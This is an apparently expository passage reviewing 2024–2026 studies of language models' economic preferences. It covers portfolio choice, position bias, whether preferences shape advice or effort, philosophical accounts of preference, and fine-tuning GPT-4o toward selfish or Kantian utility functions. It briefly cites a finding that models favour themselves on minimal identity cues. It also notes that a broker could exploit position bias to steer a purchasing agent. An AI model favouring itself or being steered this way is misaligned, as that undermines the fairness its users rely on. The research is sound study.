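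In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between risky investment portfolios. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first.

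A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities with the same formula as the logit rule. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the score of each answer as its utility. They could read the scores of seven open-weight models directly, but mostly inferred those of five proprietary models from repeated answers.

This interpretation can fail only if scores from different prompts disagree, because the scores within a single prompt always put the answers in some order. Buchanan and Foster checked for agreement across prompts in several ways, and the table gives results for some of the models. In each column, 1 is a perfect score.

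| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Transitivity was high. The paper's text reports scores from 0.957 to 1.000, but its table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857. Every model got a perfect score for preferring a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk.

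These portfolios are much easier to rank than parrots and property rights, because a simple rule can combine a portfolio's two numbers into one. The high scores therefore fit with the weaker results elsewhere, since a model can be very consistent when the options share the same few measurable features and much less consistent when it has to decide which features matter.

#### The same portfolio twice

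In another test, options A and B were the same portfolio, so a coherent chooser should give each letter half the probability. Llama 3.1 (8B) came fairly close, with an average score of 0.836, or a split of about 58 to 42. Most of the other models put nearly all the probability on one letter, usually the one that came first.

Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. That is true when the options are identical, but the tendency persists when they differ slightly, and Buchanan and Foster's correction for it hides its effect on actual choices.

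Suppose that being option A adds 3 to the score gap between the two answers, while the better portfolio's real advantage is only 1. If the better portfolio is A, A leads by $3+1=4$, and the model picks it 98% of the time. If the worse portfolio is A, A leads by $3-1=2$, and the model still picks it 88% of the time. The correction takes half the difference between the two gaps, which is 1, so the corrected data show a preference for the better portfolio even though the model would usually buy whichever portfolio came first.

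Buchanan and Foster calculated the transitivity scores after this correction. The scores are good evidence that the models have a consistent ranking of portfolios, but they don't show that a model will follow the ranking when the options are close and appear in only one order. A broker who controls the order could steer the model towards the product with the higher commission.

#### A third option that nobody should want

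Buchanan and Foster also added a portfolio C that was worse than both A and B, with a lower return and a higher risk. Under the logit rule, adding C shouldn't change the odds of choosing A over B, but it changed them for every model.

Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. If a model initially prefers A to B with odds of 4 to 1, a change that large could raise the probability that it chooses A over B from 80% to 98%, or lower it to 21%. For Llama 3.1 (8B), which scored 0.920, the odds typically changed by only about 17%.

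Such changes matter less when one portfolio is much better, because a strong preference can weaken a lot without reversing. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the ordering of the portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not. An economist can still use the order, but predicting market shares from the strength of preference, as the demand formula in the pricing game does, would be unreliable because adding a worthless product would change the forecast.

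#### Risk aversion

Finally, Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that the utility of a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, is

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive $\beta$, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

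The differences are large enough to affect investments. Suppose an agent must choose between a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with 6% and 15%. It should choose the riskier portfolio if its $\beta$ is below $4/739$, or about 0.0054. GPT-4o mini, with an estimate of 0.004, should therefore choose the riskier portfolio, and GPT-4o, with 0.007, the safer one. A firm that switched from one model to the other would change its investment policy even if it kept the same instructions.

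The formula accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected scores. This is the best evidence so far that a simple utility function can describe a language model's economic choices. The evidence comes from quick answers about two-number portfolios, with the effect of position removed. An agent that reasons before it invests might have a different $\beta$, just as reasoning reportedly changed the exchange rates between lives.

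## What a stable preference requires beyond coherent choices

A utility function fitted to a model's choices between portfolios describes those choices. An economist usually wants to predict something else, such as what the model will do next month, for another user, in a task that looks nothing like a multiple-choice question. Suppose a firm asks its purchasing agent a thousand questions about pairs of suppliers, and the answers fit a ranking in which recycled packaging is worth paying 5% extra for. The firm can rely on this result only if the agent has a *stable preference*, which requires four things:

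1. *Rewording*: the ranking stays the same when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter.
2. *Persistence*: it stays the same from one conversation to the next.
3. *Transfer*: it affects tasks other than the one that measured it.
4. *Motivation*: it gives the model a reason to act, so the model does more to bring about an outcome it ranks higher.

An agent can state a preference consistently without acting on it. It might say it prefers recycled packaging in every conversation, however the firm words the question, and still order from whichever supplier appears first on its list.

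### Which changes of wording are irrelevant

Earlier experiments showed that reordering the options or slightly changing a template can alter a model's answers. It is harder to say which changes ought to make no difference. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) examines how often models choose a premium option when the prompt presents a purchase as either pleasurable or practical. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose it when the prompt suggested pleasure. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%.

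The phrase "special treat" has the larger effect, but this is weaker evidence against a stable preference because the phrase indicates what the buyer wants, and a good human assistant would respond to it too. The source of the money seems less relevant, but it could also matter. A gift card works only in some shops, so money left on it is worth less than money left in the bank. A cleaner test would compare the model's choices when the same price is stated as $12 and as 1,200 cents.

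Both percentages are relative, so they don't show whether the ranking changed. An increase of 36% could take the premium option from 30% of choices to 41%, still a minority, while an increase of 248% could take it from 20% to 70%, a majority. No prompt wording obviously reveals the model's true ranking, either. The models leaned towards the premium option with a neutral prompt, and practical wording made them less likely to choose it. A firm's purchasing prompts are likely to be full of practical wording, so the neutral result may be the wrong one for its purposes.

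People respond to similar cues, and economists still find it useful to talk about people's preferences, so requiring that wording have no effect seems too strict. The firm can instead compare the effect of wording with the difference it cares about. If rewording the question changes what the agent will pay for recycled packaging from 5% extra to 4% or 6%, the estimate is still useful, but the firm learns very little if the answer moves between −5% and 15%.

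### Persistence without memory

A deployed model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusted, normally stay fixed between conversations. Unless the developer adds memory, the model has no record of earlier conversations. A preference can therefore persist from one conversation to the next only if the same weights and a similar prompt produce it again.

Consistent choices within one conversation are weak evidence of a stable preference. Suppose a model picks supplier A by chance in its first answer, then picks A another 99 times because its earlier answers are part of its input. An economist who counted all 100 answers would see a strong preference for A. If she had asked once in each of 100 separate conversations, she would have seen about 50 choices for each supplier.

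Some rankings do persist across fresh conversations. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested five unnamed leading models on 72 possible recipients of donations. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in every possible pair and, in separate queries, asked it to rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models could also sort the recipients alphabetically with almost no mistakes, and that order was unrelated to the preference ranking, so the models weren't just producing some arbitrary list.

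*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated motivation with their choices. Each model rated its motivation for various tasks, one task per session. In a new session, it chose between two of them and carried out its choice. Each model faced every choice twice. When it chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, its ratings of the two tasks did not differ significantly.

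A mismatch between two conversations doesn't always mean that the preference is missing, because the conversations may be about different things. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Earlier studies found large gaps between how models described themselves and how they behaved, but many relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific actions poorly even in people. Kocielnik and colleagues compare these traits with measures of the intention to do one particular thing. A firm that wants to know whether its purchasing agent will get three quotes before ordering should therefore ask the agent whether it intends to do that, rather than ask how conscientious it is.

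### From answers to advice and work

Slama and colleagues next tested whether the models' rankings affected anything else. They asked each model which of two recipients a user should donate to, and its advice correlated with its own ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

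The question "which should I give to?" is close to "which do you prefer?", so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which the researchers note may have allowed the models to use their own preferences. The result still matters in practice, because a user who asks for advice about a donation gets the model's preferences without having asked for them.

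Performance on a task is further removed from the original question. The researchers gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win the user money to donate to a named recipient. Two models did slightly better when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one tended to do slightly worse, and two showed no significant relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the least and most preferred recipients.

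No model showed a significant effect on longer tasks, which required tools such as web search or involved hacking challenges. However, the researchers used only ten recipients per model and a few dozen tasks, so they could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between advice and work. Training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs a task done well. Alternatively, the rankings may be shallow associations from the training text that affect little besides answers to questions about rankings. Testing a model with less helpfulness training could help distinguish the two, because its preferences should start to affect its work only if the first explanation is right. Nobody has yet run that test on these models, and the study's correlations can't show which explanation is correct.

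A preference can also be present but outweighed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of someone who would love to help an unqualified uncle but doesn't hire him. It also cites a finding that GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word test, yet didn't systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs. An experimenter could distinguish an outweighed preference from an absent one by making the candidates equally qualified. If the uncle then gets the job every time, the employer already preferred him, but his lack of qualifications outweighed that preference.

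### A reason to act

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, uses the everyday idea of acting for a reason to ask whether chatbots genuinely converse or just produce text mechanically. On this view, a reason combines something the agent wants with a belief about how to get it. For example, people ask questions because they want to know something and believe that their listener may know the answer. A preference for saving pandas should likewise make an agent more likely to do whatever it believes will save them.

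Suppose an agent enters an essay competition, and a sponsor will save 60 pandas if it wins. Extra effort would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points but lower its utility by 0.05. If the agent values saving the pandas at 2, the expected benefit of the extra effort is $0.05\times 2=0.10$, which is more than the 0.05 it loses. If the sponsor would instead save one cockroach, which the agent values at 0.2, the expected benefit is only 0.01. The agent should therefore write a better essay for the pandas than for the cockroach.

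Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran competitions like this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted a utility ranking for each model in each of four areas: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The outcomes in the first three areas were numbers of lives saved. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, so the models' preferences were highly coherent by the usual standard.

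Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. For each comparison, it did the same task twice. One prompt said that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other offered an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two texts in both orders, without seeing the offers. The researchers tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

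| Text written with | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Preferred outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

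Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort helped in 25 of them. The judges declared more than half of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison a tie, and the percentages exclude ties. So even if the true figure were 53.6%, the top of the interval, preferred outcomes would win only about three more comparisons per hundred than they lost.

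#### Full effort, or disbelief

An agent that really cared about pandas could still produce this result. If it doesn't mind effort, it will write its best essay whatever the prize. The prize will also make no difference if the agent doesn't believe the sponsor exists, because extra effort would then gain it nothing.

The plea for effort is good evidence against the first explanation. It improved texts written for the children's hospital, and texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than those, so the models could have done better for preferred outcomes than they did. Pleas also made essays about 17 words longer and increased their use of rare words. A model might take "maximum effort" to mean writing this way, so the plea may have changed the models' idea of what the judges wanted rather than how hard they tried. But the original prompt said that judges would choose the best essay,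 so a model trying to win already had a reason to write that way.

The explanation fits standard tests better. In the forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman reports that strong encouragement didn't improve scores on science, mathematics and programming tests, apparently because the models were already doing their best. The fact that preferred outcomes had no effect on such tests therefore shows little.

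A commenter on the post suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, did affect the work when the researchers put them in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The first point shows that the models processed that part of the prompt, but it isn't fully convincing as evidence that they believed the offer. Developers train models to avoid helping with weapons even in made-up situations, so a mention of bioweapons could reduce the quality of an essay either way. The written reasoning is more direct evidence, but it comes only from runs in which the models reasoned before writing, and a model may not write down every doubt.

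One result hinted that rankings can affect the quality of a model's work. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps in utility, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to the post, this came entirely from the policy questions, where models seemed to do worse work for policies they ranked very low, but no better work for those they ranked high. A very low ranking might therefore reduce a model's effort without a high ranking increasing it. This pattern comes from one slice of noisy data, so it needs a separate test.

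Another commenter pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* as evidence that models act on preferences. Ackerman answered that a model's rating of how much it wants to do a task may be a prediction of how well it will perform. His experiment avoids this ambiguity by holding the task fixed and changing only the outcome. Both results could easily be right, since a model might choose tasks according to a preference and then put the same effort into whichever task it gets.

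Many economic models of contracts assume that an agent works harder when success brings about something it values. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that language models did this for outcomes they had consistently chosen, including the chance to save 1,000 lives. They offered changes to the world rather than payments to the model, and they could not afford to test the most advanced models. But a firm that wants better reports from the models they did test should ask for better reports, which costs less than funding an outcome the model prefers and works much better.

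### What kind of thing a preference is

In the evidence so far, models rank options consistently across conversations and advise users accordingly, but mostly don't work harder for the options they rank highly. Whether this amounts to having preferences depends partly on what a preference is, which philosophers disagree about.

On a *dispositional* account, a preference is a set of tendencies to behave in certain ways. Someone who prefers pandas to cockroaches tends to choose pandas when asked, recommend panda charities, and make some effort when pandas are at stake. The tested models do the first two but don't seem to make the effort. A dispositionalist can say that they have part of a preference, just as someone who praises exercise but never exercises is partly committed to fitness.

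A *representational* account concerns the system's internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. Some of these theories require an internal state to carry information about the thing it represents, to have the right causal connection to it, or to have the function of representing it. Others require relations among internal states to mirror relations in the world.

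But a model can represent an outcome without wanting it, just as a thermometer carries information about temperature without preferring warmth. The linear probes that predicted a large Llama model's choices didn't show what caused them. Slama and colleagues suggest looking for causal effects with *steering vectors*, patterns that researchers add to a network's internal activity. If researchers boosted the pattern for "pandas are valuable" and the model's choices, advice and effort all changed, a representationalist would have good evidence of a preference. If only its answers to A-or-B questions changed, the pattern would look more like part of a procedure for answering them.

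According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, who discuss this view in connection with language models, stress that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

Interpretationism is the account closest to an economist's revealed utility, but it requires more than a good fit to one set of choices. The hypothesis that a model wants to save pandas predicts that it will choose to save them, advise others to do so and put in extra effort when that would help them. The rival hypothesis, that the model gives the answers a thoughtful assistant would give, predicts the same choices and advice but no extra effort, and it fits Zhou and Ackerman's results better. An interpretationist could accept the rival hypothesis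 and still say that the model has a desire, such as to give suitable answers.

The accounts disagree most about simple systems. The short program that spends half its money on each good has a reliable disposition but no inner representation of a goal. Saying that it wants a mix of both goods explains no more than the rule "spend half on each", so even an interpretationist has little reason to credit it with a desire. An economist who only needs to forecast its spending can use either description.

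### Who holds the preference

It also matters which "model" the preference belongs to. The weights of a base model can produce many characters. Tuning makes one of them the default, a helpful assistant with a recognisable manner. A prompt can add another role on top of that character, such as a buyer who cares only about price.

The firm's purchasing agent might prefer recycled packaging until the firm tells it to act as a ruthless cost-cutter, and then always pick the cheapest supplier. We could say that its preference has changed, or that it still prefers recycled packaging but is playing someone who doesn't, as an actor can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead. The second description sounds more natural, but the distinction matters little to the supplier, because the role's preference determines who gets the order.

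An experimenter can partly separate these possibilities through the role she gives the model. She could tell it to play a buyer who only minimises cost, then offer it two suppliers that charge the same price, one of which uses recycled packaging. The role gives no reason to favour either supplier, so if the model still picks recycled packaging 90% of the time, the preference must come from the assistant character or from something in the weights that affects many characters. To distinguish between these, she could have the base model continue stories about various buyers. If those buyers also favour recycled packaging, tuning didn't create the tendency, though the tendency may only reflect how people write about buyers.

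Existing results differ on how much a prompt can change a model's preferences. Slama and colleagues cite work by Lee and others, who found that models' value orientations stayed stable under a wide range of persona prompts, which suggests that the orientations do not come from the assigned role. *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, by lydianottingham, quotes a study in which a detailed ordering of values in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) brought choices 14% closer to a target ranking, so the prompt had some influence but far from complete control. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that even minimal cues about a model's identity can activate a preference for itself. This preference seems to depend on which system the model takes itself to be, and a prompt can change that.

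Which holder of a preference matters depends on who is asking. A firm that writes its own prompt and keeps it fixed needs to know the preferences of the role that prompt sets up, while a regulator worried about millions of users with different prompts cares more about preferences that stay constant across roles.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

A model that acts selfishly in a game may care little about the other player, or it may have failed to think ahead or misjudged what the other player would do. A similar problem arises when there is no other player. Suppose an agent pays 10 for extra stock to avoid a possible shortage. If it thinks a shortage has a 10% chance, its choice implies that avoiding one is worth at least 100 to it. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the figure is only at least 20. To address this, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM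 Alignment and Steering?*, ask the model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then look for the costs that best explain both.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, take on the harder case of games. They estimate a player's preferences and its decision errors at the same time. If the player ends with $X$ tokens, its partner ends with $Y$, and the environment changes by $E$, they assume that the player's utility is

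$$U=\tfrac{1}{10}\big[\,m\big((1-a)X+aY\big)-q\,|X-Y|+g\,E\,\big],$$

with $m+|q|+g=1$. The weight $m$ measures how much the player cares about money, and $a$ is the share of that concern that goes to the partner's money instead of its own. A positive $q$ means that the player dislikes inequality, and $g$ measures its concern for the environment.

The player chooses by the logit rule, but it can also err in other ways. It may give less weight to later rounds, look only one round ahead, or tend to repeat its last move. Now and then it may choose completely at random. If $p_{\text{full}}(x)$ is the probability of move $x$ when the player considers all remaining rounds and $p_{\text{one}}(x)$ is the probability when it considers only the current one, the overall probability is

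$$P(x)=(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(x)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(x)\big]+\frac{\epsilon}{11}.$$

The player looks one round ahead with probability $\omega$ and chooses randomly among the 11 possible moves with probability $\epsilon$. The fitting procedure searches for combinations of preferences and errors that make the observed moves likely.

Choices in a single situation often aren't enough to distinguish preferences from errors. In a one-round game, for example, a player might be able to contribute all 10 of its tokens or none. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to the player and gives its partner 0.8, so a player who contributes everything loses 6 tokens and its partner gains 8. A completely selfish player with a logit precision of 2 would contribute 23% of the time, but so would a slightly generous player with $a=0.2$ and a precision of 3.75. If the partner instead gained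 2 tokens for each one contributed, the selfish player would still contribute 23% of the time, but the generous one would contribute 43% of the time. This is why Abels and colleagues used 500 different scenarios for each game, and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure how much the models' choices vary.

#### Generous answers and selfish play

The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of one to five rounds. In a *public goods game*, contributions increase the players' total earnings but cost the contributor. In a *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose money if they don't contribute enough between them. In a *common-pool resource dilemma*, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt. The models also answered questions from 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, most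 of which economists and psychologists already use with people.

Without a persona, all three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in the tests, but put almost all the weight on their own in all three games. They also put much less weight on the environment in the games, and almost none on inequality in either setting.

The difference matters for predictions. If we leave the environment aside, in the last round of a public goods game a player who weights both payoffs equally should contribute everything, because each token adds to total earnings, while a player who cares only about its own payoff should contribute nothing. An economist would therefore make opposite predictions from the tests and from the games.

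Poor planning can't fully explain this gap. In the final round there is nothing left to plan, yet in every game the models' choices earned them more than the test-based estimates predicted. The word "game" or the list of payoffs may suggest to a model that it should score as many tokens as it can. The high weight on its own payoff would then reflect an objective the model inferred from the prompt. Each game had only one wording, so the experiment can't test this explanation or the rewording condition.

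#### Playing an assigned role

Abels and colleagues then gave the models personas with priorities such as caring only about the environment or equally about money and equality. The prompts described these priorities in words, without numbers. Across 23 personas, the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and at 0.83 in the preference tests.

Prompts produced large differences in behaviour. In the games, the estimated weight on the partner's money averaged 0.05 for personas meant to give it no weight and 0.93 for those meant to give it all the weight. Finer distinctions mostly disappeared. The estimate averaged 0.47 for personas with an intended weight on money of one third and 0.48 for those with an intended weight of one half.

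A high correlation can also hide large failures in individual cases. The persona that cared only about the environment should always have had an environmental weight of 1:

| Setting | Estimated environmental weight |
|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.985 |
| Preference tests | 0.945 |
| Public goods game | 0.879 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.423 |

The models may have kept to their role in the common-pool game despite the low figure. Abels and colleagues mention that some tasks may distinguish preferences less clearly than others. In this game the stock regrows up to a maximum. If a full stock regrows by 10 units a round, the players can take up to 10 units between them and leave it just as full. A perfect environmentalist could take its share of those units without harming the environment, and an observer might mistake this for an interest in money. A firm that told its agent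 to protect a resource and then saw an estimate of 0.42 would still want to know, before deploying the agent, whether it had abandoned its role or the game had obscured its preferences.

#### Predicting one game from another

The researchers also took the preferences and errors estimated in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict moves in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal planner that had the persona's intended preferences and almost never made mistakes. In most cases, the transferred estimates predicted the models' moves at least as accurately as the planner did, and they were more accurate whenever the target was the collective-risk dilemma. They were slightly less accurate in a few cases, such as predicting Muse's moves in the public goods game from its behaviour in the common-pool game.

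Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma were the most useful for predicting the other two games. Abels and colleagues suggest this is because the dilemma shares features with both. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game.

This is better evidence of transfer than anything from the preference tests, but the researchers transferred errors along with preferences, so some of the success may come from habits such as repeating the last move. They checked this within a single game by fixing preferences at the persona's targets and fitting only the errors. That version predicted new scenarios less well than the joint estimate, so the estimated preferences contributed something there. The researchers report no equivalent check for transfer between games.

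The other weakness is that the preferences may belong to the persona rather than the model. Estimates from different games correlated strongly, but these correlations compare personas with very different instructions. A model that follows its instructions in both games will produce a high correlation even if it has no preferences of its own. The result is therefore good evidence that a role can carry over from one game to another, but much weaker evidence of a stable preference in the assistant or the weights.

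A firm that wants to predict how an agent will deal with suppliers would do better to run a trial negotiation, with the prompt it plans to use, than to give the agent a questionnaire. But a trial is a limited guide if the other side follows a known script, as the partners did in these experiments, because real suppliers don't announce their strategies and may change them in response to the agent's behaviour.

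## Training a model on a chosen utility function

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly took models as their developers had released them and tried to work out what they preferred. Researchers can test the installation claim more directly by writing down a utility function, training a model on choices that maximise it, and checking whether the model's later choices follow it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, training one version to maximise only its own payoff and another to give equal weight to its payoff and a moral principle. They used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, which is now old, so the results are more informative about the method than about current systems.

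### How the models played before training

The researchers used three games, each with four payoffs $T>R>P>S$. In the *sequential prisoner's dilemma*, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second sees this before making the same choice. Both get $R$ if they cooperate and $P$ if they defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$. In the *trust game*, the first player chooses whether to invest, and both get $P$ if he doesn't. If he invests, the second player either returns money, so that both get $R$, or keeps it all, so that she gets $T$ and he gets $S$. In the *ultimatum game*, the first player proposes either an equal split, which gives each player $R$, or an unequal one, which gives him $T$ and the second player $P$. The second player can refuse the unequal split, and then both get $S$.

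Each model played every game 50 times with each of six sets of payoffs, in separate conversations. It gave its choices in both roles and an estimate of how many other participants would choose the same. The table shows the percentage of the time that players cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas. The human figures come from an earlier study of 112 people.

| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
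|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30 | 31 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, asked to be selfish | 66 | 100 | 34 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the standard prompt, Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to do what it thought would maximise its points. A player who sees the other cooperate always earns more by defecting, but GPT-4o almost always cooperated, contrary to its prompted objective. It cooperated in 90% of runs even in the game where defecting earned 90 points and cooperating earned 45. Its behaviour hardly changed when the researchers varied the payoffs or raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000.

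The wording of the instructions mattered more. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 95% of the time with the instructions that the human participants had read, but only 2% of the time with a version rewritten for language models. The researchers call the two patterns similar, but a player who rewards defection needs a very different utility function from one who punishes it.

The persona prompt was meant to make GPT-4o play selfishly without any training, by telling it to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible. GPT-4o then cooperated less often when moving first, but it almost never exploited a player who had cooperated. It also cooperated far more often after a defection, even though this could only lose it points. A prompt describing the moral principle produced almost the same play as no persona in the prisoner's dilemmas, but in the ultimatum games it reduced the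 share of unequal offers GPT-4o accepted from 92% to 52%.

OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini made almost perfectly selfish choices without a persona. Lu and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training objectives explain this. Another likely reason is that reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, while GPT-4o was limited to 20 characters for its whole reply. The selfish persona might have worked better if GPT-4o had been able to write out its calculations.

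### Two utility functions and 400 solved games

The selfish agent's utility is its expected number of points, given its beliefs about the other player. The second agent follows a principle associated with Immanuel Kant, that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. For a strategy $x$, its utility is

$$U(x)=(1-\kappa)\,\text{Own}(x)+\kappa\,\text{Mirror}(x).$$

$\text{Own}(x)$ is again the expected number of points given its beliefs. $\text{Mirror}(x)$ is the expected number if the other player used the same strategy. Lu and colleagues set the Kantian weight, $\kappa$, to 0.5.

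Both agents had fixed beliefs, taken from the human data: 33% of opponents cooperate when moving first, 28% return cooperation, and 11% cooperate after a defection. A sample game in the paper has payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34. A selfish player who cooperates first expects $0.28\times81+0.72\times34=47.2$ points, against 43.7 from defecting, so it should cooperate first. When moving second, it should always defect.

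The paper's example does not give the Kantian agent's best strategy, but the same numbers determine it. The table averages over the two roles because the agent is equally likely to move first or second.

| Strategy | Own | Mirror | Kantian utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| Cooperate first, always defect second | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, then copy the other player's move when second | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

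The selfish agent should choose the middle row, and the Kantian agent should choose the bottom row. The Kantian agent earns 1.5 points less against real opponents by copying, but two players who both copy earn 81 points each.

For each agent, the researchers solved 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. They selected 320 in which the agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality. Each training example contained the game, a system prompt describing the agent's goal, and a worked solution that ended in the best strategy. The researchers then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to reproduce the solutions.

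This is supervised fine-tuning, so the earlier formula for reward tuning with a KL penalty doesn't describe it. Training penalises the model for departing from the text of the solution, but not in proportion to the points its strategy would lose. A model can therefore learn to give the usual answer without learning what makes it best.

### Targets and estimates

After training on only 400 examples, the selfish agent never returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas, whereas GPT-4o had done so 98% of the time. To check whether training had produced the intended utility function, Lu and colleagues fitted a more general function to each agent's choices in all three games. Besides the Kantian weight, this function has a *guilt* weight, the utility lost for each point by which the agent is ahead, and an *envy* weight, the utility lost for each point by which it is behind. They used the agent's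 stated beliefs in the fit and allowed for noise with the logit rule.

| | Envy | Guilt | Kantian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish agent, estimate | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Kantian agent, estimate | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Humans | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Training succeeded most clearly on the Kantian agent's Kantian weight. The agent's guilt weight should have fallen to zero, but it only fell from 0.61 to 0.44. At 0.44, if the agent defects on a cooperator and earns 90 to the cooperator's 10, it loses about 35 utility points to guilt.

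The selfish agent's estimated guilt is about the same as the average human participant's, and its estimated Kantian weight is higher. The Kantian weight moved away from its target, rising from 0.05 to 0.17. Lu and colleagues suggest that the data may not be enough to determine this weight, because $\text{Own}$ and $\text{Mirror}$ are equal when an agent expects others to act as it does. This explanation fits the prisoner's dilemmas poorly, since the selfish agent always cooperated when moving first and never when moving second, yet expected others to cooperate about half the time at each decision point. Their other explanation, that the training set was too small or too narrow, is more plausible.

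The researchers present the estimates as a summary of behaviour, not a measurement of the model's true preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise recommends revealed-preference tests for diagnosing a trained system rather than for showing that it has a stable utility function. The estimates also vary between accounts of the experiment. An essay by three of the researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, gives untrained GPT-4o a guilt weight of 0.67 and an envy weight of 0.18, about five times the figure in the February 2026 paper.

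### Where the selfish agent isn't selfish

Individual games show more clearly what went wrong. In one prisoner's dilemma, $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ are 90, 45, 15 and 10. The selfish agent expected 50% of players to return cooperation and 47% to cooperate even after a defection. Lu and colleagues note that its choice conflicts with its beliefs but don't print the sums, which are

$$\text{cooperate first: } 0.50\times45+0.50\times10=27.5,$$

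$$\text{defect first: } 0.47\times90+0.53\times15=50.25.$$

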